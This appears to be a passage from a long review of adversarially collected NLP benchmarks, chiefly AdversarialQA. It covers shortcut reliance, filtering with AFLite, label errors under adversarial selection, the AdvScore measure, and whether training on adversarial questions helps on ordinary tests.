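Position was the easiest shortcut for BERT to learn, which fits the finding that models given all three shortcuts learned position most readily. For RoBERTa, the easiest was word matching. Štefánik's and Mikula's teams both used a larger RoBERTa in their training comparisons. If that model also learns word matching most easily, even a fairly small number of questions with overlapping words could be enough to teach it the shortcut. On Natural Questions, position was by far the easiest for both models, so how easily a shortcut is learned depends on the data as well as the model.

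### Do AdversarialQA scores reveal reliance?

Štefánik and colleagues took ten models trained on SQuAD and ranked them by reliance on the five shortcuts. They then ranked the same models by EM on each of six tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau looks at every pair of models and counts whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

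A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite ones, and two unrelated rankings should give about 0. Ten models make 45 pairs. The ranking by AdversarialQA score and the ranking by low shortcut reliance put 39 pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order, with one tie, so τ = (39 − 5)/45 ≈ 0.76. The table also gives the agreement for three of the individual shortcuts.

| Test | All five shortcuts | Question-word distance | Keyword match | Answer length |
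|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.47 |

These figures come from the paper's full correlation matrix. A summary table elsewhere in the paper gives 0.78 for AdversarialQA and 0.87 for TriviaQA. Recalculating the AdversarialQA correlation from the published rankings gives 0.76, which matches the matrix, so the 0.78 is probably an error.

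AdversarialQA's 0.76 is too high to be luck, because tau would usually fall within 0.25 of zero if the ten models were in random order. But its lead over SQuAD could easily be chance. SQuAD's 0.70 reflects 37 pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order. The lead also depends on how the shortcuts are combined. Štefánik and colleagues averaged each model's five ranks. Averaging the reliance percentages instead gives a tau of 0.73 for AdversarialQA and 0.76 for SQuAD, which puts SQuAD ahead. Several of the ten models are also versions of RoBERTa or ELECTRA, so they are not ten independent cases.

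General ability probably explains much of the agreement. The smaller BERT model scored lowest on both AdversarialQA and SQuAD, and relied on shortcuts the most. Any test that separates strong models from weak ones will partly match the ranking by shortcut reliance, even if none of its questions are designed to defeat a shortcut.

AdversarialQA scores ranked the better models poorly, and the choice among those models matters most in practice. Four of the five differences between the AdversarialQA ranking and the reliance ranking involve the four models that rely least on shortcuts. A DeBERTa model ranked first on AdversarialQA with a reliance of 4.07%, ahead of a large ELECTRA model with a lower reliance of 3.61%. NewsQA and Natural Questions did worse, ranking T5 first with a reliance of 4.65%.

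TriviaQA had the highest agreement of the six tests, even though training on it produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts. A dataset full of shortcuts can therefore still rank models well. Natural Questions was about as good as SQuAD for training but nearly useless for ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that its unusual passage format makes it a test of how well models cope with that format.

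There may also be a problem with the data. The paper links to a version of Natural Questions that pairs each question with a whole passage and is meant for training models that represent texts as numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions*. This version has no marked short answers. The researchers must have obtained short answers from somewhere, because the ten models scored between 44 and 68 EM, but the paper doesn't explain how. The 0.09 is therefore best treated as provisional.

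### When scores improve and reliance does not

Rankings of different models mix reliance with general ability. Mikula and colleagues avoided some of this by starting from the same small BERT and training it on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, each meant to reduce one chosen shortcut at a time:

- Resampling repeats the training questions that the shortcut can't solve until they are as common as the others.
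- LearnedMixin combines the model with a second one that relies heavily on the shortcut, so that the main model has to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain.
- Confidence regularization lowers the model's confidence on questions that the shortcut-reliant model finds easy.

They repeated this for six cues and tested the results on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table gives averages over the six cues.

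| Method | Gap for the targeted cue | EM on the harder side | Change in F1 on the three outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.45 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.33 |

LearnedMixin reduced the gaps the most but also lowered scores on the outside tests the most. It made the model worse on the harder questions too, so its smaller gap did not come from better answers to those questions. Confidence regularization improved the outside scores but left the gaps almost unchanged.

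The same thing happened on AdversarialQA alone. The largest gain, 1.4 F1, came from confidence regularization aimed at question-word distance, yet the gap for that cue widened from 8.6 to 9.7 points. LearnedMixin cut the answer-length gap from 12.5 points to 0.9, but the AdversarialQA score fell by 0.9 F1. The score changes are small and come from single training runs, and the researchers had tuned their settings on the distance cue. Still, these results give no reason to treat a higher AdversarialQA score as proof that a training method has removed a shortcut.

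Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on others, much as filtering a dataset for one artifact can concentrate another. When Mikula and colleagues used LearnedMixin to reduce reliance on keyword matching, the gap for that cue fell by 2.6 points, but the gaps for answer length and question-word distance grew by 3.0 and 2.2 points, respectively.

### Larger models

Mikula and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa relied less on shortcuts than a smaller one. But *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023) found that GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, still relied on them.

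The researchers had GPT-4 edit passages in ways that should defeat known shortcuts, rather than splitting existing questions into easy and hard ones. GPT-4 added a distracting sentence, put more words between the answer and the nearest question word, and reworded the text around the answer to reduce its overlap with the question. At each step, a program kept the version that most misled the weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers then read the results and discarded passages in which the edits had affected the correct answer. On the 247 SQuAD questions that remained, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.4 on the original passages to 69.8 on the edited ones.

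Editing a passage can make it harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. As a control, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the passages and rephrase the answer sentences without targeting any shortcut, which lowered F1 to 79.2. With the targeted edits, F1 was about nine points lower still. Because this compares versions of the same question, it is better evidence of cause than a gap between two groups of questions.

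A later 2023 version of GPT-4 lost about as much on a new set of edited passages, falling from 74.6 to 55.8 F1. Levy and colleagues took this as a sign that the weakness was unlikely to shrink as models improved. But two versions of one model, released within months of each other, are too few to establish a trend, and much stronger models have since replaced both.

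## Are the questions hard for every model, or only for the one they were written against?

AdversarialQA's questions were hard for every model researchers tested around 2020, but BERT and RoBERTa each did worse on the questions written against it than its other results would predict. Some of the difficulty has little to do with reading skill, because keeping only the questions a model gets wrong tends to select ones that are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers.

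### Retraining the adversary

Each adversary scores 0 EM on its own part of AdversarialQA, because the interface rejected every question the adversary answered correctly. To find out how far this depended on chance, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model ten more times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. The table gives the retrained models' average scores on the development sets.

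| Model and questions | Original adversary, EM | New copies, EM | New copies, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF on D(BiDAF) | 0 | 10.7 | 20.4 |
| BERT on D(BERT) | 0 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa on D(RoBERTa) | 0 | 15.7 | 25.8 |

A newly trained copy of BERT could answer about a fifth of the questions the original got wrong, so those failures were specific to one training run. Some recovery is inevitable because the dataset keeps only questions the original got wrong. Suppose writers submit 100 questions that any given copy has an even chance of answering correctly. The original will miss about 50, which enter the dataset, and a new copy will then answer about 25 of those. Writers who reword a question until the model gets it wrong probably find many borderline cases like these.

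Most of the difficulty remained after retraining, though. People scored 59.2 EM on the same D(BERT) questions, three times the score of the new copies of BERT.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested SQuAD-trained copies of each model on the other adversaries' questions. These are EM scores on the test sets:

| | SQuAD | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
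| BERT | 74.8 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.2 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 16.1 |

Questions written to be hard for one model are also hard for others. BERT scored 29 points lower on D(RoBERTa) than on D(BiDAF), although neither set was written against BERT. BiDAF scored even lower on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF.

BERT and RoBERTa each still did relatively worse on the questions written against them. RoBERTa led BERT by 2.5 points on D(BiDAF), which was written against neither model. It led by 6.9 points on D(BERT) and trailed by 1.2 on D(RoBERTa), so being the adversary seems to have lowered each model's score by about four points. (The retraining test gives BERT 18.9 on D(BERT)'s test set instead of 24.4, which would make its drop larger. The paper doesn't explain the difference.) BERT kept a small lead on D(RoBERTa) even after both models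 had trained on SQuAD and all of AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues take as a sign that each type of model may have its own weaknesses.

Questions written against a weak model also quickly became outdated. With the same combined training, RoBERTa reached 74.1 F1 on D(BiDAF), close to the human score of 78.5.

### Filtering with eighteen adversaries

Three adversaries are too few to show how much a test depends on which adversary is used. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared 18 in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They could afford that many because they filtered existing questions instead of paying people to write new ones. The questions came from two entailment datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

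Their filter was a version of AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data (10% for the entailment datasets), then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on a random portion of the training examples in this form. Use it to predict the labels of the other training examples and of all the test examples. Repeat this 64 times with different random portions.
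3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove every test example that scores at least 0.75, meaning that 48 or more of the 64 classifiers got it right. Also remove the most predictable training examples above the same threshold, up to a fixed number per round.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples until a round finds too few predictable training examples or the training set reaches a target size.

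In the original AFLite, every example can help train the classifiers. Phang and colleagues changed this so that the classifiers never trained on the test examples. With most adversaries, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

They then trained all 18 models separately on the full training data and scored them on each filtered test. Filtering with a stronger model produced a test that was harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with a large DeBERTa model, the strongest of the 18, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

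The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. It changed most on the two entailment datasets, where all the scores fell within about ten points of each other when the adversary was strong, so a few questions could change a model's rank. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing. In either case, the rankings are of little use for choosing between models.

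Models also ranked lower when the filter used the same pre-trained model. Nearly all fell several places out of 18, apart from the weakest, which could not fall further, and none rose. The evaluated models and the filters were trained separately after pre-training, so the handicap must come largely from what the models learned in pre-training. The quirks in the retraining test, by contrast, disappear with a new random seed.

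Such a handicap could affect which models people build. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could climb the ranking by pre-training a new model only on text the adversary never saw, so that it makes different mistakes from the adversary.

### Questions on which people disagree

Five people had labeled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets kept only examples on which at least three of them (60%) agreed. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test set, but 73.2% on the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. For almost every adversary, agreement on the examples removed in the first round was about 91%.

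The better the adversary, the more its filter favored examples that people disagreed on. Phang and colleagues can't say whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest that low-agreement examples could still be useful if a model had to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of the majority label. With ordinary accuracy scoring, however, the comparison between models ends up depending on the most disputed labels.

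### Below chance on Adversarial NLI

Phang and colleagues did a smaller test on two datasets that people had written against a model, AdversarialQA and Adversarial NLI. Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) collected the second dataset in three rounds to give models a moving target. People wrote against BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third.

After training on MNLI and SNLI, about half of the models scored at chance on the first round, while the stronger ones did much better. On the later rounds, most models scored at chance, with the exception of the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa, the model those rounds were written against, scored well below chance.

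On AdversarialQA, almost every model scored above 20 F1 and 10 EM, and nearly all did worse as the adversary got stronger. Stronger models still tended to score higher, so the collected questions distorted the ranking less than the strictest filters had. The evidence that questions are especially hard for the model they were written against is weaker here, because only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, were also adversaries. These adversaries were also weaker than the ones that had distorted the filtered rankings most.

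A score below chance can't measure ability, since a model that understood nothing would still get about a third of the labels right. The score is this low because the selection removed the examples that RoBERTa models tend to get right. Bowman (2021) generalizes the argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. If a model makes any mistakes, it will score zero on a test built entirely from them, however good it is. Similar models will also do badly. The same could happen to a careful person, because even good readers disagree with the majority on some questions.

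Bowman objects especially to papers that cite low scores on Adversarial NLI without mentioning how the dataset was collected. One such paper used the results to claim that language models ignore negation. Bowman's argument applies to absolute scores, and he treats comparing models on such tests as a largely separate question. AFLite avoids scores of exactly zero because its classifiers are weak, but it can still lower scores by an arbitrary amount.

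### Are the questions harder for people too?

Bartolo and colleagues estimated human performance by picking one validator at random for each question and comparing that person's answer with the writer's. The validators were crowdworkers without special expertise.

| Human score | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test F1 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Test EM | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Development F1 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

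Human F1 fell by about five points on both sets, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same range, the SQuAD-trained BERT fell from 60.5 to 28.9 on the test sets. Most of the added difficulty was therefore specific to models, which is the method's goal.

The fall in the human scores is harder to interpret because, like the falling validation rate, it could mean that the questions were harder or that more of them were flawed. The scores probably understate the fall, since Bartolo and colleagues seem to have calculated them after discarding questions that no validator could answer, and they discarded more of these from D(RoBERTa).

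### How wrong answers build up

Adversarial collection selects for questions that contain writers' mistakes. As the adversary improves, these make up a larger share of the dataset because fewer sound questions are kept.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong reference answer. The adversary answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and fails on the other 190. It also "fails" on the 50 faulty ones, so the dataset accepts 240 questions, of which 21% are faulty. If *e* is the share of faulty submissions and *a* is the adversary's accuracy on sound questions, the faulty share of the accepted questions is:

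e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Validation removes many of the faulty questions, but not all. AdversarialQA kept a test question if at least one of three validators gave the writer's answer. If each validator, working independently, matched a sound answer 60% of the time and repeated a writer's mistake 10% of the time, about 94% of the sound questions and 27% of the faulty ones would pass.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Questions accepted | Faulty share | Faulty share after validation |
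|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% | 3% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% | 7% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% | 23% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% | 60% |

AdversarialQA was close to the first row, because workers beat even RoBERTa with 44% of their questions. Its test sets are therefore probably reasonably accurate. A benchmark builder who applied the same checks with an adversary that almost never answers incorrectly would end up with a dataset full of mistakes.

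Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this build-up in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Two teams have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images, so one can count the wrong labels directly. By the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one standard classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong.

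The worked example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the adversary never gives the same wrong answer as the writer. In Guo's data, the median classifier was marked wrong on only 53% of the mislabeled images, presumably because a wrong label often names something similar to what the image shows. If the adversary had given the writer's wrong answer on half of the 50 faulty questions, those questions would have been rejected, and 12% of the accepted questions would be faulty instead of 21%.

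Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a set of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. The official answer is disputed for 19% of all questions, 44% of those that a typical single model fails, and 66% of those that six models all fail. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but missing it is weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

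The figure for AdVQA, which people wrote to fool a model that answers questions about images, is only 10.5%. Guo had expected it to be higher than the figure for VQA v2, and suggests that it is lower because AdVQA excludes questions that annotators judged invalid. This is encouraging for AdversarialQA, which was also written against a live model and checked by people. But Guo proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and AdVQA's writers may simply have asked clearer questions.

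Other kinds of benchmark have the problem too. *RankJudge* (2026), a test of models that grade conversations, reports a hand check of 120 items in which noise and ambiguity rose only among the hardest. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists wrong answers among the defects of a widely used exam for language models.

### AdvScore: hard for models but not for people

Model scores alone can't separate a good adversarial question from a bad question. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which is high if skilled people tend to answer a question correctly and skilled models don't. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of every respondent and the difficulty of every question from the same set of answers. The probability that a respondent of skill β correctly answers a question of difficulty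 θ is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

The third quantity, γ, is the question's discriminability, or how strongly success depends on skill. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the US state or the country. Skill doesn't help much with it, so γ is near zero and everyone's probability of answering correctly is near one half. "Who founded Tbilisi?" may have an equally low success rate, but people who know more do better on it, so its γ is higher.

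A question's score is then:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

- μ is the probability of a correct answer for skilled people minus that for skilled models, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group.
- δ is the amount by which the probabilities vary among expert people. It is meant to penalize ambiguity.
- κ rewards discriminability. Sung and colleagues define it with an integral, which for positive γ simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ).

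Suppose skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a γ of 2. People then have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models have a 27% chance, so μ, the difference, is 0.46. κ is 0.86, and if the experts don't vary, AdvScore is also about 0.86. If γ were zero, both groups would have a 50% chance and AdvScore would be zero.

Sung and colleagues scored four datasets using answers from humans and ten models released between 2020 and 2024. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, and TrickMe is the quizbowl set by Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues. FM2 contains claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle has questions that combine two facts.

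| Dataset | AdvScore | μ | δ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 on. TrickMe had the highest score of the four in 2020, but it declined sharply as newer models entered the comparison. AdvQA declined least, even though its writers worked against DistilBERT and T5, both far weaker than the best models of 2024. Questions can therefore stay difficult for models much stronger than the ones they were written against, at least for a year or so. Today's models are much stronger than any of the ten compared, so these scores don't show how difficult the questions are now.

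The comparison also depends on who answered the questions. AdvQA's human respondents included teams of trivia experts, while all of Bamboogle's were crowdworkers. One person, asked who directed the highest-grossing film, replied "No idea". A dataset can get a higher AdvScore just because its respondents know more.

The formula has two further weaknesses. First, the penalty δ does little about ambiguity. When γ is zero, every expert has the same 50% chance of answering correctly, so δ is also zero, and μ keeps the ambiguous question's score down. Second, δ is larger for questions that separate one expert from another, so the formula penalizes what is normally a virtue. In the table, the datasets with the highest κ also have the highest δ.

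The other weakness is that AdvScore rates people and models on a single scale of skill. If skilled people are above skilled models on that scale, μ is positive for every question with a positive γ, and if they are below, μ is negative for every such question. AdvScore therefore can't easily represent a dataset in which some questions are harder for people and others are harder for models. *AI, Take the Wheel* used the same approach to write questions for a trivia tournament, and found both kinds among them when it compared the accuracy of people and AI systems on each question.

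AdvScore is still a better way to judge an adversarial test than a low model score, because it requires evidence that people can answer the questions. The main obstacle to using it is that it needs many answers from skilled people. Sung and colleagues did not apply AdvScore to AdversarialQA.

### Several adversaries, and leaving them out of comparisons

The simplest remedy, which Phang and colleagues recommend, is to leave the adversary out when measuring a test's difficulty or ranking models. Their results suggest also leaving out, or at least marking, other models with the same pre-training. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge the actions of AI agents, leaves out the adversary in this way. It used three small models to sort examples by difficulty, then checked the sorting only on other models. Examples that were hard for the small models were also relatively hard for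 the others. The benchmark kept mostly examples of medium difficulty, which may also have excluded some of the faulty labels that are more common among the hardest examples.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once, so that a question can't qualify just by exploiting the quirks of one training run. Phang and colleagues expect that a varied group would also spread the handicap more fairly among the models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of reasoning tasks, used a mild form of this. Its builders made each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. The benchmark therefore keeps many questions that the reference models can answer, but both were Google Gemini models and may well have shared weaknesses.

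Using more adversaries doesn't guarantee that a test will hold up against later models. The builders of a legal multiple-choice test filtered its questions until one model, seeing only the answer options, did no better than chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) then tried eleven other models and reports that nine did no better than their bias toward certain answer positions would predict. The other two did better, so the filter had not removed the cues that stronger models could use.

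Adding adversaries also increases the share of wrong labels. In Guo's ImageNet experiments, that share grew by a factor of about 1.34 each time extra classifiers halved the number of surviving images. Phang and colleagues warn that using several adversaries would not stop the filter from favoring disputed examples.

A strict selection therefore needs equally strict checking afterwards. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them, which scored 22%. Both relabelings agreed that 444 of the images showed the labeled object and nothing else from ImageNet's list. The same 36 models scored 44% on those, so the images were still hard for models that hadn't been used to select them.

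## Does training on adversarial questions help with ordinary questions?

Training on adversarial questions usually makes a model better at other adversarial questions, but experiments have produced conflicting results for ordinary ones. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that models usually got worse at ordinary questions. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller experiment.

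A shortcut that relies on artifacts in one dataset should work less well on another. So if adversarial training stops a model from using such shortcuts, the model should do better on out-of-domain tests, which come from a different source than its training data.

Such tests are only a rough check, because two datasets can share an artifact. Suppose word matching solves 75% of the questions in an outside test. A model that relies on it might answer 90% of those questions and 60% of the rest correctly, for a total of 82.5%. It would score higher than a model that ignores word matching and answers 81% of both kinds correctly. Scores also depend on how closely the training questions resemble the test in subject and style.

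### Training on AdversarialQA

Bartolo and colleagues trained models on the 10,000 training questions in each part of AdversarialQA and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. They tested the models on SQuAD and on the questions in Natural Questions and DROP that a model can answer by marking a single span. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten training runs.

| Model and test | Trained on SQuAD | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
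|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa on SQuAD | 82.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| RoBERTa on Natural Questions | 62.8 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa on DROP | 39.4 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| BERT on SQuAD | 82.7 | 80.6 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| BERT on Natural Questions | 68.2 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
| BERT on DROP | 28.9 | 50.6 | 47.6 | 47.4 |

Training on adversarial questions lowered scores on SQuAD, and stronger adversaries led to larger drops. Some loss was inevitable because the comparison model had trained on the same kind of question as the test. Bartolo and colleagues found it remarkable that training on D(BiDAF) lowered the score by only two or three points.

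Natural Questions is a fairer test, since it differs from both kinds of training data. Models trained on D(BiDAF) scored slightly better on it than models trained on SQuAD, and models trained on D(RoBERTa) scored slightly worse. RoBERTa's 4.1-point gain from D(BiDAF) is uncertain, because the scores of the SQuAD-trained runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

The gains on DROP were much larger, at 12 to 22 points. But DROP's writers had also tried to write questions that BiDAF would get wrong, so their questions may resemble AdversarialQA's more than ordinary ones.

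BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, learned little from adversarial questions. Its F1 on SQuAD was 54.3 after training on SQuAD and about 20 after training on any part of AdversarialQA. Even on D(BiDAF), its F1 was higher after training on SQuAD (15.7) than after training on D(BiDAF) itself (11.6).

Bartolo and colleagues suggest two reasons why questions written against stronger adversaries were worse training data for SQuAD. The questions became less like SQuAD's, and BERT and RoBERTa may have been unable to learn much from questions designed to beat them. Wrong reference answers, which become more common as the adversary improves, could also have contributed.

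Questions written against a weak model were still useful for training a stronger one. On D(RoBERTa), RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 after training on SQuAD, 39.9 after training on D(BiDAF) and 41.0 after training on D(RoBERTa). Questions written against BiDAF, a 2016 model, were therefore almost as useful for training as those written against RoBERTa itself, even though D(BiDAF) had become a fairly easy test.

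The loss on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added questions from AdversarialQA to SQuAD's full training set. RoBERTa scored 86.3 F1 when trained on SQuAD alone and between 86.5 and 86.7 with one part of AdversarialQA added. This is unsurprising, because SQuAD's questions outnumbered the adversarial ones by almost nine to one.

In Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues' experiments, adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD also improved F1 on Jia and Liang's altered passages, which test word matching more directly. BERT's score rose from 73.7 to 80.1, RoBERTa's from 82.4 to 83.4 and ELECTRA's from 85.0 to 86.1. About half of BERT's gain may reflect general improvement, since BERT also gained three points on unaltered SQuAD.

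### A randomized comparison

AdversarialQA and SQuAD also differ in their writers and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the adversary's effect. To isolate it, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model.

All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The passages came from a version of Natural Questions, and the researchers trained both adversaries on 23,100 of its questions. Workers wrote five questions per passage for a base pay of $0.75. Those with an adversary earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The threshold for a wrong answer was the same as in AdversarialQA, but workers could also submit questions that the adversary answered correctly.

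The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. Its 741 writers produced more than 150,000 questions, about 50,000 per group. Other workers checked around a fifth of these, and the researchers discarded all the work of any writer whose checked questions were at least 20% invalid.

Kaushik and colleagues then built matched training sets. If a passage had, say, two questions that fooled BERT, it contributed two questions to each of three sets:

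- The "fooled" set received the two successful questions.
- The "random" set received two of the five questions written against BERT, chosen regardless of success.
- The standard set received two of the five questions written without a model.

Each of these sets had 11,330 training questions. The researchers made three more sets the same way from the questions written against ELECTRA, each with 14,556 training questions. Without this matching, one set could be larger than another or contain more questions about difficult passages.

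They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set and tested them on 12 datasets from a 2019 competition on generalization in reading comprehension. These include SQuAD, Natural Questions, trivia, biomedical questions and school exams. The table gives the average EM over all 12, calculated from the published scores for the sets based on BERT.

| Trained model | Fooled | Random | Standard |
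|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Standard questions were the best training data on average for all three models. BERT did better when trained on the standard set than on the fooled set in all 12 tests, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. On SQuAD, for example, it scored 56.4 EM with the standard set and 42.6 with the fooled set.

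Models trained on the adversarial sets usually did better on AdversarialQA. RoBERTa scored 21.9 EM on D(RoBERTa) when trained on the fooled set, compared with 12.8 when trained on the standard set. It also gained about ten points on D(BERT) and six on D(BiDAF). BERT benefited less, and it did better on D(BiDAF) when trained on standard questions.

The 12 outside tests also included exceptions. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on the fooled set and 38.1 after training on the random set, but only 24.4 after training on the standard set. This agrees with the large gains on DROP from training on AdversarialQA. On Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored about the same with the random and standard sets (48.1 and 47.9). Kaushik and colleagues suggest this may be because all the training passages came from that dataset. But RoBERTa scored only 41.6 with the fooled set, which used the same passages,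 so familiar passages were not enough by themselves.

The disadvantage of adversarial data was smaller when ELECTRA was the adversary. RoBERTa averaged 43.4 when trained on the fooled set, 45.0 on the random set and 45.6 on the standard set. ELECTRA itself did badly with both the fooled and standard sets, averaging around 21 with each. BERT's score on SQuAD fell from 56.4 with the smaller standard set to 31.5 with the larger one, and the paper doesn't explain why.

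### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

On most tests, training on a random sample of questions written to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded, worked better than training only on those that did. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model explains their results better than succeeding does.

The gains on adversarial tests fit that conclusion. RoBERTa scored 21.3 on D(RoBERTa) when trained on the random set, almost as high as the 21.9 with the fooled set and far above the 12.8 with standard questions. Trying to fool BERT was evidently enough to make the questions useful for this test.

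But it doesn't fit the losses on the outside tests, which came mostly from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa's average fell by 1.3 points from the standard set to the random set and by another 4.6 from the random set to the fooled set. BERT and ELECTRA show the same pattern.

Writers' mistakes are one likely cause, since nobody had checked most of the successful questions individually. For example, the fooled set includes "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" This combines two questions, so it is unclear which words the answer should include.

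Selection also changed the mix of questions. The table gives counts for some question words in the BERT development sets, which have 1,130 questions each.

| Question word | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers wrote fewer of them, and the ones they wrote were less likely to fool it. "When" questions made up 13% of the standard set but only 4% of the questions that fooled BERT. Training on those questions therefore gives a model few examples of a type that is common in ordinary tests.

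Kaushik and colleagues also labeled 100 questions from each set by type. Numerical reasoning appeared in 11 of the questions that fooled the model, 18 of the random ones and 7 of the standard ones. This difference might help explain the gains on DROP, but the samples are small, and the sets written against ELECTRA showed no such increase.

As a remedy, they suggest asking workers to edit existing questions until the model fails, instead of writing new ones. Editing would keep the adversarial questions close to an ordinary mix of topics and question types. They did not test this approach.

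### Reconciling the experiments

The AdversarialQA experiments and the randomized study had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, training on adversarial questions lowered scores on SQuAD and usually raised them on other adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues emphasize how small the losses were with D(BiDAF), but BiDAF was a much weaker adversary than either of the ones Kaushik and colleagues used. When BERT was both the adversary and the model being trained, training on adversarial questions instead of standard ones lowered its F1 on SQuAD by 7 points in the AdversarialQA experiments and by 12 points in the randomized study.

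When adversarial training does worse on ordinary questions, what that shows also depends on the training data it was compared with. Bartolo and colleagues compared it with training on SQuAD, which had a built-in advantage on the SQuAD test. Kaushik and colleagues compared it with training on new standard questions, which did better on SQuAD without that advantage. Their result is therefore better evidence that ordinary writing produces more broadly useful data. However, their passages were short introductions to articles, while Bartolo and colleagues' AdversarialQA used SQuAD's own passages, so training on it may have kept some of the benefit of training on SQuAD.

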